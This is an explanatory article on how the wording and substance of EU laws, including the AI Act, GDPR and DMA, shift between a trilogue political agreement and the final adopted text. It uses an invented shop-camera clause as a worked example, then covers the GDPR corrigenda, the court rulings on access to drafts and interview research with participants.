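# How the substance of AI law changes between the political deal and the final text

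## How a political agreement becomes an EU law

Lawmakers often announce a deal on a new law before its full text exists. This is usual for large technology laws in the European Union, and it happened with the General Data Protection Regulation, the Digital Markets Act, the Digital Services Act and the AI Act. When the last negotiating session ends, the negotiators announce a *political agreement*, a provisional deal on the points that divided them. Some articles have finished wording by then, while others exist only as a draft or as a principle not yet written in legal language. Officials and lawyers then usually spend months writing the missing parts, checking the whole text and translating it into the EU's 24 official languages before the votes that make it law.

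The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes a law. The European Parliament, whose members (MEPs) are directly elected, and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 national governments, must then adopt an identical text. The treaties allow up to three readings, but Parliament and Council seldom use them all because they negotiate before they vote. *Understanding trilogue*, Del Monte's 2025 briefing for Parliament's research service, reports that they settled 86 per cent of the 415 files under this procedure at first reading in the 2019 to 2024 parliamentary term, and the rest at an early second reading.

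### Mandates

Before it negotiates, each institution adopts a *mandate*, the position its negotiators work from. Anyone can later check the result against it. In Parliament, the responsible committee amends the Commission's proposal in mostly public meetings. A majority of its members can then decide to negotiate on that basis, and a tenth of all MEPs can demand that the full Parliament vote on the decision. Del Monte records 20 such challenges to 187 committee mandates in the 2019 to 2024 term, none successful.

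In the Council, a working party of national officials examines the proposal, largely out of public view, and passes it to Coreper, the committee of member states' ambassadors to the EU. Ministers often adopt the Council's position themselves as a "general approach", which the Council publishes. The Commission's mandate is its own proposal.

Suppose the Commission proposes a law on cameras in shops, with this clause: "Shops shall delete camera recordings of customers within 30 days." Parliament's mandate cuts the period to 7 days. The Council's mandate extends it to 60 days and lets shops keep any recording that the police have requested. All three versions are public, so at this stage anyone can see what each institution wants.

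### Trilogues and the four-column document

The institutions then negotiate in *trilogues*, closed meetings between Parliament, Council and Commission that the treaties do not mention and that developed as an informal practice in the 1990s. The European Parliament's handbook on the procedure (2020) describes who takes part. The rapporteur, the MEP who steers the file, leads Parliament's team, and the committee's chair or a vice-chair presides over it. Every political group may also send a "shadow" rapporteur. The government that holds the Council's six-month presidency negotiates for all 27 governments, usually through its ambassador. The other 26 normally have no negotiator present and depend on the presidency's reports. The Commission sends a senior official or, for important files, a commissioner.

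Officials and assistants do much of the drafting between these sessions, in *technical meetings*. In principle, the staff put into words what the politicians have decided. Del Monte concedes that the line between the political and the technical is not always clear, and cites researchers who found that people from Parliament and the Council also have bilateral contacts outside the trilogues and technical meetings.

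Negotiators all work from one table, the *four-column document*. Three columns set out the Commission's proposal, Parliament's mandate and the Council's mandate, row by row, and the fourth holds the draft compromise. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) is an example, a note in which the presidency prepared the ambassadors for the third trilogue on the AI Act. Staff had held ten technical meetings in the ten weeks since the previous trilogue. A green row meant that staff had provisionally agreed on the wording, and a yellow row meant the same, subject to final checks by Parliament. Red rows and words in square brackets had to wait until the politicians settled larger questions, such as which uses of AI to prohibit.

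Reading across such a table reveals small concessions. In one green row, Parliament had asked that high-risk AI systems meet their requirements with "reasonably foreseeable misuses" in mind, but the fourth column contained the Commission's sentence, without that phrase. In a yellow row on the risks that a provider must identify, Parliament's whole list, from health and safety to democracy and the environment, was in brackets.

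The presidency also used the note to ask for a new mandate. The Council's position had exempted micro and small firms from the high-risk rules on AI for credit scoring and for pricing life and health insurance. The presidency wanted to drop this exemption, arguing that the effect on people's rights would not depend on the company's size. The presidency therefore needs a new decision from the Council's ambassadors to go beyond its mandate, and that decision leaves a written record.

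Outsiders see little of this while it is going on. The environmental law organisation ClientEarth complains in *Transparency of the EU legislative process* (2025) that the public gets only the opening positions, the rapporteur's oral reports to the committee, and the outcome. EU judges have been ruling on access to the tables since 2018. In the shop-camera talks, the row for the deletion clause would now be red and read "within [X] days", because staff cannot choose between 7 and 60.

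### From the announcement to the Coreper letter

In the last trilogue, the politicians negotiate the points still marked red, and nothing is agreed until everything is agreed. In the invented case, they decide that the period for keeping footage will be shorter than the 30 days the Commission proposed, and leave their staff to settle the exact number. The Council gives up its exception for the police. The press release says that shops "will have to delete footage of customers in less than a month".

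Technical meetings then resume, largely with the same people as before. Parliament's Code of Conduct for negotiators, printed in its handbook, entitles advisers from the political groups to attend meetings that follow up a trilogue. The formal limit on what these people may do is a single sentence of the code, which requires Parliament and the Council each to consent expressly "at the appropriate level" before anybody alters a provisional agreement. This stops one side from altering the text alone, but it is less help where the negotiators agreed on a principle before anyone had drafted the wording. The phrase "at the appropriate level" also seems to leave room for officials to approve some changes without going back to the politicians. First readings have no time limit, and the pressure to finish comes from the approaching end of a presidency or parliamentary term.

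After some weeks of this, the shop clause has become two paragraphs and a recital, one of the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law:

> 1. Within 14 days, shops shall delete camera recordings that identify a customer.
> 2. Paragraph 1 does not apply to recordings that a shop keeps to investigate theft.
>
> Recital: Recordings in which a shop has blurred customers' faces should not count as identifying a customer.

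This compromise text goes to the member states' ambassadors in Coreper, who meet in private and do not formally vote. The presidency judges whether enough governments support the text to reach the Council's qualified majority, which is 15 of the 27 states with at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. If they do, Coreper's chair writes to the chair of Parliament's committee that the Council will approve Parliament's position, provided Parliament adopts exactly this text. For the AI Act, that letter was dated 2 February 2024.

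Governments sometimes use this moment to publicly reopen a deal. ClientEarth cites the directive on companies' duty to check their supply chains for harm, which Germany and Italy opposed in February 2024, two months after the trilogue agreement. The final law covered far fewer companies than the negotiators had announced. In March 2024, governments also withheld their approval from the nature restoration law, but the Council adopted it in June without rewriting it.

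### The votes and the lawyer-linguists

Parliament must publish the outcome of the last trilogue and put the provisional agreement to the committee responsible. The committee accepts or rejects it in a single vote, so it cannot remove the theft exemption and accept the rest.

The text then goes to the *lawyer-linguists*, the lawyers in Parliament and the Council who check it for legal consistency and align its language versions. According to Parliament's handbook, they first assemble a consolidated text in the language of the negotiations and send it for translation. They revise the original under the EU's drafting rules, working with the committee secretariat and the Council's staff, and then bring the other language versions into line with it. Where a proposed change seems to need it, they consult Parliament's negotiators and call a meeting of national experts. The work usually takes eight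 weeks from the Coreper letter. The lawyer-linguists may change the law's form, its terms and cross-references and the order of its provisions, but not its substance. In the shop law, they correct an article that refers to "paragraph 3" of the deletion clause, which has only two paragraphs.

The full Parliament then votes in public. It votes on the agreement as a whole unless it decides, at the request of a political group or a twentieth of its members, to vote on amendments. Any amendment that passes sends the text back to the Council for renegotiation, so MEPs who dislike one clause have to weigh that objection against the whole law. The EU's General Court observed in 2018 that legislators adopt most trilogue agreements without substantial amendment.

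The wording should be finished before Parliament's plenary vote because, under Article 294 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, if the Council approves Parliament's position, the law is adopted in the wording of that position. In principle, the text does not change after the vote. The AI Act was an exception, because Parliament voted before the wording was final. The Council of the European Union (2024) reported that MEPs had adopted the whole compromise on 13 March as a single amendment, number 808. According to a footnote, the text had "not yet undergone legal-linguistic finalisation".

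The Council then adopts the law, normally without debate, and can only accept or reject Parliament's wording. After the President of Parliament and the Council presidency sign it, the law is published in the *Official Journal*, the EU's legal gazette. It enters into force twenty days later unless it specifies another date.

### Corrigenda

A *corrigendum* is a formal correction of errors without a new legislative procedure. Parliament adopted its first rule on corrigenda in 2007 (*EP Rules of Procedure, Rule 204a*, 2007). The committee that proposed the rule attributed errors mainly to time pressure, the involvement of at least three institutions and the number of languages, according to the summary on Parltrack, a website that follows EU legislation. It was Rule 241 in the 2023 edition of Parliament's rules and is Rule 251 in the 2025 edition (European Parliament, 2023, 2025).

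When someone finds an error in a text that Parliament has agreed with the other institutions, the President of Parliament first obtains those institutions' consent to a correction, called a corrigendum. The committee responsible then examines the draft corrigendum and passes it on if it is satisfied that the draft corrects a real error. The President announces the corrigendum at the next session, and it counts as approved unless a political group or a twentieth of the MEPs asks for a vote within 24 hours.

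An amendment changes what the legislators decided. It needs a proposal from the Commission and the agreement of both Parliament and Council, and it applies from its own date onwards. A corrigendum, at least in theory, restores what they had decided, so lawyers generally read the corrected words as if they had been there from the start. The distinction therefore depends on what counts as an "error", which the rule does not define. Putting back an exemption that the negotiators agreed on and a typist left out is a correction, but adding the same words is an amendment if the negotiators never agreed on them. Often only the negotiating documents can show which it was.

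Parliament uses corrigenda both before and after a law is published. If it votes on a text before the lawyer-linguists have finished revising it, a corrigendum adds their revisions to Parliament's position so that the Council can adopt the corrected version. The legal information service DataGuidance (2024) reported that the AI Act's corrigendum of April 2024 corrected language, numbering and references. A corrigendum can also correct a law after publication, sometimes years later, and is then published in the *Official Journal* like the law itself.

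### Languages, articles and recitals

Negotiators usually work on an English text, but all language versions of a regulation are equally authentic. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed this in *CILFIT* (1982), along with the principle that interpreting a provision involves comparing the versions. If one version took precedence, most people could not fully rely on the law in the language they read.

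*Stauder* (1969) is an early example of how an error in one language version can create a dispute for the whole Union. The Commission had authorised cheap butter for people on welfare. The German text seemed to require them to show a coupon bearing their name, while other versions asked only for a coupon that could be traced to them. The Court refused to read the German text in isolation and chose the reading that burdened people least. Parliament's procedure follows the same principle. If at least one language version of a text needs no change, Parliament's President looks for a "linguistic remedy" instead of accepting an amendment. *Terminology for Parliamentary Work* (2024), a glossary from Parliament's terminology unit, TermCoord, quotes the rule.

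The Finnish version of the shop law has "14 weeks" instead of "14 days". Nobody notices until after publication, and a corrigendum then fixes the error.

Articles are the binding part of a law. Recitals use "should" where articles use "shall", and under the institutions' joint drafting guide they should not contain rules. The Court has held that a recital may help interpret a rule but cannot itself be one, and that nobody can rely on a recital to depart from what an article provides. Recitals still matter a good deal because many articles contain a word that could have two meanings, and a judge, regulator or company lawyer who has to choose between them will look to the recitals first. Governments can also win changes to recitals more easily, so one that cannot get an exemption into an article may still get a sentence in the recitals on how to read it.

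### Five kinds of change

The shop clause went through every kind of change that commonly separates a deal from a final text.

The 14-day period *fills a blank* that the negotiators left on purpose. They set a limit, so the staff had authority to choose a number within it. This is the least contentious kind of change, though not always trivial. A period of 29 days would also have respected the deal, and MEPs who had asked for 7 would have had reason to feel cheated.

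The agreed wording was "recordings of customers", which the drafters changed to "recordings that identify a customer". They could defend the new wording as clearer, but it excludes every recording that shows a customer only from behind. To find out whether a rewording matters, one can look for specific cases that the old words covered and the new ones do not.

The recital's sentence on blurred faces narrows the clause. A regular customer may be recognisable by a coat or a walk, and under the wording of paragraph 1 alone the shop would have to delete that footage. The recital gives the shop an argument for keeping it. A recital can also widen a clause, for instance by explaining that a coat or a walk may identify somebody.

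Paragraph 2 adds an exemption. The deal left no blank for it to fill, and the Council had given up a narrower exception at the last trilogue. Because the deal is provisional until the votes, the negotiating teams were free to add the exemption if both knowingly accepted it. But it changes the deal described in the press release, and it needs consent from people who had authority to give it.

The Finnish 14 weeks and the stray "paragraph 3" are cases of *correcting an error*. Nobody wanted either.

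In practice, people disagree about what counts as a clarification or a correction. Those who wanted an exemption tend to call it a clarification, and people who lost something in the corrections tend to doubt that the original text was wrong.

### The baseline problem

Showing that the substance of a law changed late requires comparing the final text with an earlier *baseline*. Several baselines are possible, and the answer for the same clause depends on which one is used.

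| Final shop clause compared with | What appears to have happened |
|---|---|
| The Commission's proposal | A shorter period, a narrower scope and an exemption |
| Parliament's mandate | The period doubled, and an exemption came in |
| The Council's mandate | The period fell from 60 days to 14; the police exception gave way to one that shops apply themselves |
| The press release | The promise on time holds, but the exemption is new |
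| The last four-column document | Staff filled the blank, reworded the scope, and added a recital and an exemption |
| The first full text, as sent to Coreper | Nothing except corrections |

Comparing the final text with the mandates shows whether negotiators kept to their instructions, and comparing it with the press release shows whether the public was told the truth. Only a comparison with the last four-column document isolates the changes made after the announcement, and that document is the hardest to get. Del Monte reports experts' complaints that these tables are scattered across databases and that the institutions often fail to publish them, even late. Using the first full text as the baseline suggests that the lawyer-linguists did nothing wrong, which may be true, but it hides everything that staff wrote before Coreper saw the text.

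The press release is a poor baseline for tracking later changes, though people are tempted to use it because it is public and short. A two-page summary leaves out most of a hundred-page law, so an exemption that seems new in the first full text may have been in the fourth column of the negotiating document for months.

In the AI Act table of 2023, the Council marked additions and deletions against the Commission's 2021 proposal, and Parliament did the same in the text it adopted in March 2024. These markings show that a phrase was added after the proposal, but not whether it was added before or after the political agreement. Finding that out requires comparing two compromise texts.

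### Finishing work or second negotiation

Officials who defend the stage between the political deal and the final text regard it as necessary finishing work. They argue that politicians in late-night talks can settle how strict a rule should be but cannot draft a hundred consistent articles, and that a law with gaps and contradictions would serve nobody. They also consider the safeguards sufficient, because neither side can change the agreement alone, the ambassadors and the committee see the full text before they approve it, and Parliament can still vote it down.

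Critics see the drafting after a political deal as a second negotiation that fewer people can observe. One word can decide who falls under a duty, and they object that a small circle of officials and advisers chooses it after the announcement, when the public believes the matter is closed. ClientEarth argues that secrecy in trilogues in general favours lobbyists with the money and contacts to find out what is going on, and the critics say the same of the weeks after the deal. They also give little weight to the final votes, because a parliament that must accept or reject the whole law will rarely reject it over one paragraph.

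Both sides would agree on the number of days and the Finnish weeks, but they would disagree about the rewording and the recital. They would disagree most about who asked for the theft exemption, when they asked for it, and whether the MEPs who had just seen the police exception withdrawn knew that the theft exemption had replaced it.

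## Data protection law and the first rulings on access to drafts, 2015 to 2018

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs how companies and public bodies in the EU may use personal data. Its negotiators had written almost the whole text before they announced a deal in December 2015, and the little drafting that remained drew less comment than the corrections of 2016 and 2018. In the same years, an ombudsman and a court considered who may read draft laws during negotiations.

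### The deal and the adopted text

The Commission proposed the GDPR in January 2012 to replace a 1995 directive. Parliament adopted its position in 2014 and the Council in June 2015. By July 2015 the four-column table ran to 683 pages, according to Statewatch, a civil liberties group that published the restricted document. By 27 November officials had a full consolidated text, which is listed in EDRi's *General Data Protection Regulation*, the digital rights association's collection of drafts. Some passages were still in brackets when the presidency referred the ambassadors to this text in a Council of the EU note before the final trilogue. The presidency asked them to confirm its proposed compromises and the matching recitals.

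The negotiators reached agreement on the evening of 15 December, as Agence Europe's *Council and Parliament agree on new personal data protection rules* (2015) reported. Parliament's civil liberties committee endorsed the text on 17 December and Coreper confirmed it the next day, according to a Council press release reprinted in CR International (2015). The committee's chair, Claude Moraes, confirmed the compromise in a letter to the ambassador of Luxembourg, which then held the presidency, and the Council circulated the letter to the governments. Such letters usually go from the Council to Parliament. This one went the other way because Parliament had completed its first reading in 2014, so the Council would adopt the text first and Parliament would approve it at second reading.

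Lawyers who read the December 2015 compromise expected few changes, and they were largely right. Herbert Smith Freehills' *Finding a data compromise* predicted some "tweaking around the edges", and a January 2016 article for Bloomberg BNA described the 204-page compromise as very close to the final text. Inside Privacy's *GDPR comparison Dec 2015 vs Apr 2016* (2016) marks the differences between the compromise and the adopted version, beginning with the title, where "natural persons" replaced "individuals". "Natural person" is the legal term for a human being, as opposed to a company, so the change did not affect who was protected.

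The lawyer-linguists also renumbered the law. The December text still followed the numbering of the Commission's proposal, with letters for inserted articles. The article on data protection officers moved from 35 to 37, and the one on fines from 79 to 83. Some of the old numbering survived. The published German version of Article 15(4) referred to a "paragraph 1b" that the adopted article does not have, and as late as May 2018 the law firm Dillon Eustace (2018) told its clients that the rule on data protection officers was in Article 35.

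The points the institutions had publicised did not change. SCL's *Agreement on GDPR* (2015) reprinted part of Parliament's press release on the deal, which covered fines and consent by minors. The adopted law allows fines of up to 4 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. It sets 16 as the age at which children can consent to online services without their parents, and lets governments lower this to 13.

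Any late concessions in the GDPR are therefore more likely to date from before the announcement than after it, and a comparison that starts in December would miss them. Finding them would require comparing the consolidated text of 27 November with the compromise of 15 December, which few people could have done in time. The Austrian parliament received the English compromise on 16 December, according to its register of Council of the European Union documents, but the German version only on 29 January 2016, six weeks after the ambassadors had confirmed the text.

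### The corrigenda of 2016 and 2018

The Council adopted its position on 8 April 2016, Parliament approved it on 14 April, and the *Official Journal* published the regulation on 4 May. The first corrigendum, in October, corrected only the German, Estonian, Italian and Hungarian versions, according to the Council of the EU's *Legislative Acts and Other Instruments* (2016).

The second set of corrections was much larger. On 19 April 2018, five weeks before the GDPR began to apply, the Council's legal service circulated corrections to every language version under a procedure for "obvious errors". Governments had eight days to comment. The Council of the EU's *Legislative Acts and Other Instruments* (2018) lists the corrections separately for each language, with 15 corrected passages in English and 38 in German. *EU corrects its GDPR shortly before the deadline*, an article in the Swiss trade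 magazine Organisator, put the document's length at 386 pages. According to the consolidated text *General Data Protection Regulation (EU GDPR)*, the corrections appeared in the *Official Journal* on 23 May, two days before companies had to comply.

Most of the changes fix cross-references, grammar or terms. The following ones altered, at least on paper, who had to do what.

| Provision and language | Wording before | Wording after | Difference on paper |
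|---|---|---|---|
| Article 37(1)(c), English, French, Spanish and others | Large-scale processing of sensitive data "and" criminal records | Sensitive data "or" criminal records | Either kind of data makes a data protection officer compulsory |
| Article 25(2), German | By default, "grundsätzlich nur" (in principle only) necessary data | "nur" (only) necessary data | No hint of exceptions |
| Article 3(2), Spanish | People who "residan" (reside) in the Union | People who "se encuentren" (are) in the Union | Visitors gain protection against firms based abroad |
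| Article 28(3)(g), German | A contractor deletes or returns the data | It also deletes existing copies | A missing duty appears |
| Article 32(1), German | Security measures include a list of examples | The list applies "gegebenenfalls" (where appropriate) | The duty becomes more flexible |
| Article 65(1)(a), all versions | One authority objects "or" the lead authority rejects the objection | One objects "and" the lead authority does not follow or rejects the objection | The European board of authorities steps in only if the dispute persists |
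| Article 70(1)(o), all versions | The board accredits certification bodies | The board approves certification criteria | The board loses a task |

Lawyers paid most attention to Article 37, which obliges some organisations to appoint a data protection officer, an expert who monitors compliance and deals with the supervisory authority. The duty applies to public bodies and to organisations whose core activity is large-scale, regular and systematic monitoring of people. Point (c) extends it to organisations whose core activity is large-scale processing of "special categories" of data, such as health, religion or political opinions, or of data on criminal convictions. The original text had "and" instead of "or" between these two kinds of data, so an organisation seemed to need both before point (c) applied, and very few have both. Dillon Eustace warned that the change might require more organisations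 to appoint an officer.

Two facts suggest that "and" was a mistake. The corrigendum was meant to align all language versions, and its German list contains no correction to point (c) because the German text already had "oder" (or). A court comparing the language versions, as EU law requires, would have had to choose between the two meanings. The data protection authorities, which then met as the Article 29 Working Party, had also already advised organisations to read the word as "or". In a note on Mondaq, a site that republishes such notes, a law firm pointed out that the correction followed the Working Party's guidelines. The firm also called the changes relatively minor or clerical, and reported that member states had requested many of the corrections for their own languages.

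### One firm under both wordings

Suppose a private laboratory analyses blood samples for clinics in Ireland and Germany. It holds test results for 400,000 patients but no criminal records. It is not a public body and does not monitor anyone.

Under the original English text, the Irish office could conclude that it needed no data protection officer because it processed sensitive data but no data on convictions, while the German office had to appoint one under the same article. Since the corrigendum, both versions require an officer. The laboratory must choose someone with expert knowledge of data protection, give that person the resources for the job, publish their contact details and notify the supervisory authority. It may not instruct the officer on how to do the work or dismiss them for doing it. The fine for failing to comply can reach €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover,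 whichever is higher.

If the Irish office had followed the authorities' guidelines, it already had an officer, and the corrigendum changed little in practice. If it had relied on the words of the regulation, it learned of a new duty about a month before the deadline. A corrigendum generally applies retroactively, so the laboratory could not have argued with much confidence that the duty began only in May 2018.

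The laboratory also has a website where patients sign up for an e-mail when their results are ready. Under Article 25(2), the default settings must ensure that the laboratory processes only the data necessary for each purpose. The original German wording included *grundsätzlich*, which in legal German usually means "as a rule" and so implies exceptions. A German lawyer could have argued from that wording, but not from the corrected sentence, that the laboratory might in a justified case also record by default which pages a patient had looked at.

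Organisator went much further, arguing that a company sending a newsletter could previously ask for the customer's name as an optional detail, to greet them properly, but could now ask only for an e-mail address. This seems to go too far. The article covers what a company collects by default, which does not include a name that a customer types into an optional field. The English and French versions also never contained a counterpart to *grundsätzlich*, so the company could not safely have relied on that word even before the change.

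Some less publicized corrections had more effect on people's rights. The GDPR covers companies outside the EU that sell to people in the EU, even if those customers are only visiting, but the Spanish version had limited this to residents. Under that wording, the rule did not cover an American on holiday in Madrid. The German wording of Article 28 would have allowed a payroll contractor whose client had changed supplier to return the data and keep its own copy.

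Other corrections narrowed rights that had appeared broader in one language version. According to a note on Mondaq, the Romanian version of Article 21 had appeared to give people a right to object to processing on any of the legal grounds in Article 6(1), including consent and contract. The corrected text limits the right to two of those grounds, tasks in the public interest and the legitimate interests of a company or third party.

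The corrections to Articles 65 and 70 are closer to being amendments, because they concern the powers of the European Data Protection Board, where national authorities decide cross-border disputes. Under the original wording of Article 65, an objection from one authority was enough to bring a case before the board, even if the lead authority was willing to accept the objection. The corrected wording requires a continuing disagreement, which matches the procedure in Article 60(4). Article 70 had given the board the job of accrediting certification bodies, which Article 43 gives to national authorities. Both corrections resolve contradictions within the law, which is a good reason to regard the original wording as a mistake. But the mistake in Article 65 was not obvious from that article alone, and the governments had eight days to notice it.

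A third corrigendum, the Council of the EU's *Legislative Acts and Other Instruments* (2020), corrected 14 language versions in October 2020. The Spanish version had required a company to answer a person's request within one month but omitted the words "without undue delay", which other versions included. The omission remained for more than two years after the law took effect.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

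At the same time, there was a dispute over who may read unfinished texts. Emily O'Reilly, then the European Ombudsman, opened an inquiry into trilogues in 2015 and published her conclusions in July 2016. The Ombudsman investigates complaints about the EU's institutions but cannot issue binding decisions. Her staff inspected two closed files, on mortgage credit and clinical trials, and she questioned the three institutions and consulted the public.

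She argued for openness because the real decisions were being made in trilogues, and voters could not hold anyone responsible for compromises they could not see. In the 2009 to 2014 parliamentary term the institutions settled 85 per cent of laws at first reading, up from 29 per cent two terms earlier, and trilogue agreements rarely changed afterwards. She called the four-column document the "map" of the negotiation, because readers can compare successive versions to see when an institution gave up its initial position. She also wanted to remove the suspicion that well-connected groups were reading the tables while everyone else waited.

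O'Reilly also accepted the institutions' main argument, that elected representatives need some privacy to negotiate. In a complex file, one side may concede a point early in the hope of a return concession later, and withdraw it if nothing comes. If the public saw the first concession immediately, people might think it was final, and the negotiators would then hesitate to concede anything. She therefore proposed that the institutions release these tables, with the completed compromise text, promptly after the talks ended.

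Her proposals are less clear about the period after a deal. She noted that technical meetings often precede or follow a trilogue, and saw no need to publish the names of the officials who attend, because politicians must endorse the outcome "in the following Trilogue". After the last trilogue, the only check left to politicians is approval of the complete text in Coreper and in committee. She also gave priority to the tables drafted ahead of each trilogue, which do not include drafts that officials write after the final session. She said citizens could request papers from technical meetings, and that the institutions should publish lists of documents to make that easier. But her proposed lists covered papers tabled during the trilogue negotiations, so citizens might not know that a later draft existed to request.

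### De Capitani v Parliament

Emilio De Capitani, a former official of the European Parliament, asked Parliament in 2015 for the tables of ongoing trilogues. For two tables on the EU's police agency, Europol, Parliament released the first three columns, which were already public, and withheld the fourth. The fourth column contained the provisional compromise text in one table and the Council presidency's preliminary positions on Parliament's amendments in the other.

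Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's law on access to documents, allows institutions to refuse access if disclosure would seriously undermine a decision still being made, unless the public interest in disclosure outweighs that harm. Parliament argued that publication would expose its negotiators to public pressure and make the presidency warier of sharing information. It added that nothing in the column was certain, because nothing is agreed until everything is agreed.

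The General Court rejected these arguments in March 2018. It considered trilogues part of the legislative procedure and therefore subject to the principle of openness. The withheld passages were ordinary legislative work on Europol's tasks, its relations with national authorities and the composition of its management board, and the Court did not find them sensitive. It considered that citizens have a democratic right to express opinions on a provisional agreement. It also thought disclosure would not confuse the public, who could understand that a provisional text might change.

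The Court and the European Ombudsman disagreed about how outsiders would react to drafts published during negotiations. The Ombudsman feared that they would read an early concession as final and that negotiators would then hold back. The Court expected readers to understand that a draft could change. Neither had much evidence, because the institutions had published so few tables during negotiations that nobody could observe how people reacted.

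De Capitani won his case almost two years after the Europol regulation had become law. The ruling covered only requests for access and did not require the institutions to publish tables on their own initiative. They could still refuse access in duly justified cases.

In 2020 somebody asked for the trilogue documents on a vehicle emissions regulation, and the Council blacked out parts of the fourth column in six of them. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the Council of the EU's refusal* (2021), which followed a complaint, explains that the Council also uses the four-column template internally. Those fourth columns contained its red lines, the issues on which it might be flexible and its possible compromises, none of which it had shared with Parliament. The Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, accepted that the Council could keep this strategy secret while talks on those points continued, but wanted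 it disclosed once the negotiators had reached a compromise. At her request, the Council also released in full three tables that it had shared with Parliament but overlooked.

Public access in such cases therefore depends on whether the other side has already seen the document. Draft wording that the institutions exchange after a political agreement meets that test. The argument that secrecy protects bargaining is also weaker at that stage, because the politicians have made their main concessions, but it still applies, since negotiators can trade one unfinished clause for another.

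### What participants say about trilogues

*Transparency and Trilogues* (2022), by Päivi Leino-Sandberg, a law professor in Helsinki, draws on 63 semi-structured, anonymous interviews from 2015 to 2020 with people in Parliament, the Commission, the Council, national administrations, the European Central Bank and the Ombudsman's office. She concentrated on laws that require scientific or technical knowledge, so her findings are more relevant to technology law than to EU law in general.

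Her interviewees said that technical meetings settle most matters, sometimes so many that the politicians only confirm the result. None of them could reliably tell a technical question from a political one. An official of Parliament's legal affairs committee said that everything controversial is political, and that seemingly technical matters can suddenly become so. Parliament's officials can suggest solutions in technical meetings without a mandate, and participants are expected to exchange ideas freely. A Council lawyer said drafters insert "where appropriate" to win over one delegation and "if necessary" for another. The list in Article 32 of the GDPR contains a qualifier of that kind, which was missing from the German version.

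Speed makes the result harder to control. One participant in the Council's work described being asked to review 100 pages for a meeting two days later and admitted that people sometimes miss things. An assistant in Parliament guessed that MEPs outside the negotiating team simply follow voting lists, and an MEP estimated that between a third and a half know what they are voting on.

In the interviews, a deputy ambassador remembered one case in three years of a government reopening a deal, when the German chancellor Angela Merkel intervened on car emissions. A parliamentary assistant who had followed more than 30 trilogues had seen no deal reopened. Leino-Sandberg writes that after the talks the outcome undergoes only a formal linguistic check.

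These statements come from memory, and the last interviews took place before the governments' revolts of 2023 and 2024, which included Germany's attempt to undo the agreement on ending sales of petrol and diesel cars by 2035. The statements also cover less than they seem to, because the people quoted were thinking of governments or MEPs who openly reopen a finished agreement. They would not have counted it as reopening the deal if both negotiating teams quietly rewrote a clause in a technical meeting, and might well have seen that as normal work. The same interviews suggest this, since so many decisions are taken in technical meetings.

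Some outsiders learned about the negotiations despite the secrecy. MEPs and their assistants told Leino-Sandberg that they depend on lobbyists for expertise because Parliament employs few specialists. One assistant had passed news of the negotiations to friendly consumer organisations, which leaked it to the German media. In April 2022, Leino-Sandberg tried to find out which laws in a large climate package had reached trilogues. Parliament's enquiry service directed her to a database search that returned 151 files to check one by one. She got the answer from an MEP who replied to her on social media and a rapporteur she met in the security queue at Helsinki airport.

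*Organized interests and trilogues in a post-regulatory era of EU policy-making* (Greenwood and Roederer-Rynning, 2021) describes a wide network of such contacts between negotiators and interest groups. Defenders of the system can cite these as evidence that trilogues are more open than they look, but the paper concludes that this access cannot replace transparency. Citizens and members of national parliaments usually don't know what is in the fourth column, even when well-connected lobbyists do.

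The institutions' practical objection to more disclosure is that people write less down when they expect others to read it. Leino-Sandberg cites Piet Van Nuffel of the Commission's legal service, who thought the 2018 judgment might discourage negotiators from entering compromise wording in the fourth column at an early stage. O'Reilly had raised a similar worry about unrecorded talks. If negotiators did stop recording early compromises, later readers would lose the only document that shows when a phrase entered a law.

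### Asking for a draft in 2025

The institutions still do not routinely publish the fourth column. Leino-Sandberg reports that after the Ombudsman's inquiry, the Council promised to publish its mandate, the four-column documents without the fourth column, and its final position once Coreper had examined it. According to ClientEarth, the institutions had carried out only two of the Ombudsman's proposals by May 2025, so anyone who wants a draft still has to request it. In 2023, a second judgment in De Capitani's favour, against the Council, confirmed that people can also request documents from the Council's working groups.

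The institutions can take up to 30 working days to give a first answer to a request for documents. On 30 January 2024 ClientEarth asked the Council for the dates and agendas of the trilogues on a packaging law. The Council extended its deadline on 21 February and replied on 13 March, nine days after the negotiators had reached their deal. The agendas it released referred to row numbers in a four-column table that ClientEarth could not see. In a case about the Digital Markets Act, Parliament answered on time but sent an outdated version of the table.

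The right of access covers drafts written after a political agreement, because they are documents drawn up in a legislative procedure. But the Council's commitment to publish resumes only once Coreper has examined the text, which is too late for anyone who wants to see how officials arrived at it. For the GDPR, Coreper examined the text three days after the deal. Even if the interval is two months, someone who requests a draft on the first day may receive an answer only shortly before Coreper approves the text, and challenging a refusal would take longer than that. Most outsiders who have read such drafts in time have read leaked copies, as with the GDPR table in July 2015 and the AI Act in January 2024.

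## The Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, 2022

In spring 2022 the EU reached political agreements on two laws for online services, four weeks apart. Each time, outsiders waited weeks to read what the negotiators had agreed. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) restrains "gatekeepers", companies such as Apple, Google and Meta whose services many businesses rely on to reach customers. The Digital Services Act (DSA) sets out what online services must do about illegal content, advertising and the risks that the largest services create. France held the Council presidency and negotiated both laws for the member governments.

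### The leaked Digital Markets Act

The negotiators announced the DMA deal on 24 March. Frontier Economics' *Finalisation of the Digital Markets Act* (2022), written in April, still relied on the press conference and short public statements. An almost final text leaked in mid-April and soon circulated widely in Brussels, according to *The leaked (almost final) DMA text* (2022), a post on the competition law blog Chillin'Competition that offered readers a copy.

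The leaked document, *Digital Markets Act* (2022), is a 348-page, four-column table dated 8 April, fifteen days after the deal of 24 March. It is a useful baseline because readers can check whether a surprising clause had a precedent in either mandate. However, they cannot tell from it which parts the politicians agreed in the deal and which their staff wrote afterwards.

The news site Euractiv reported several unexpected last-minute changes to the text. PYMNTS's *EU's Digital Markets Act Has Some Unexpected Last-Minute Changes* (2022) summarises that report, and IAPP (2022), an association of privacy professionals, lists the subjects: the preamble, default settings, installing apps from outside the official store ("sideloading"), access terms for search engines and other services, data, and messaging. Judging by the table, most of these changes were probably less sudden than they seemed.

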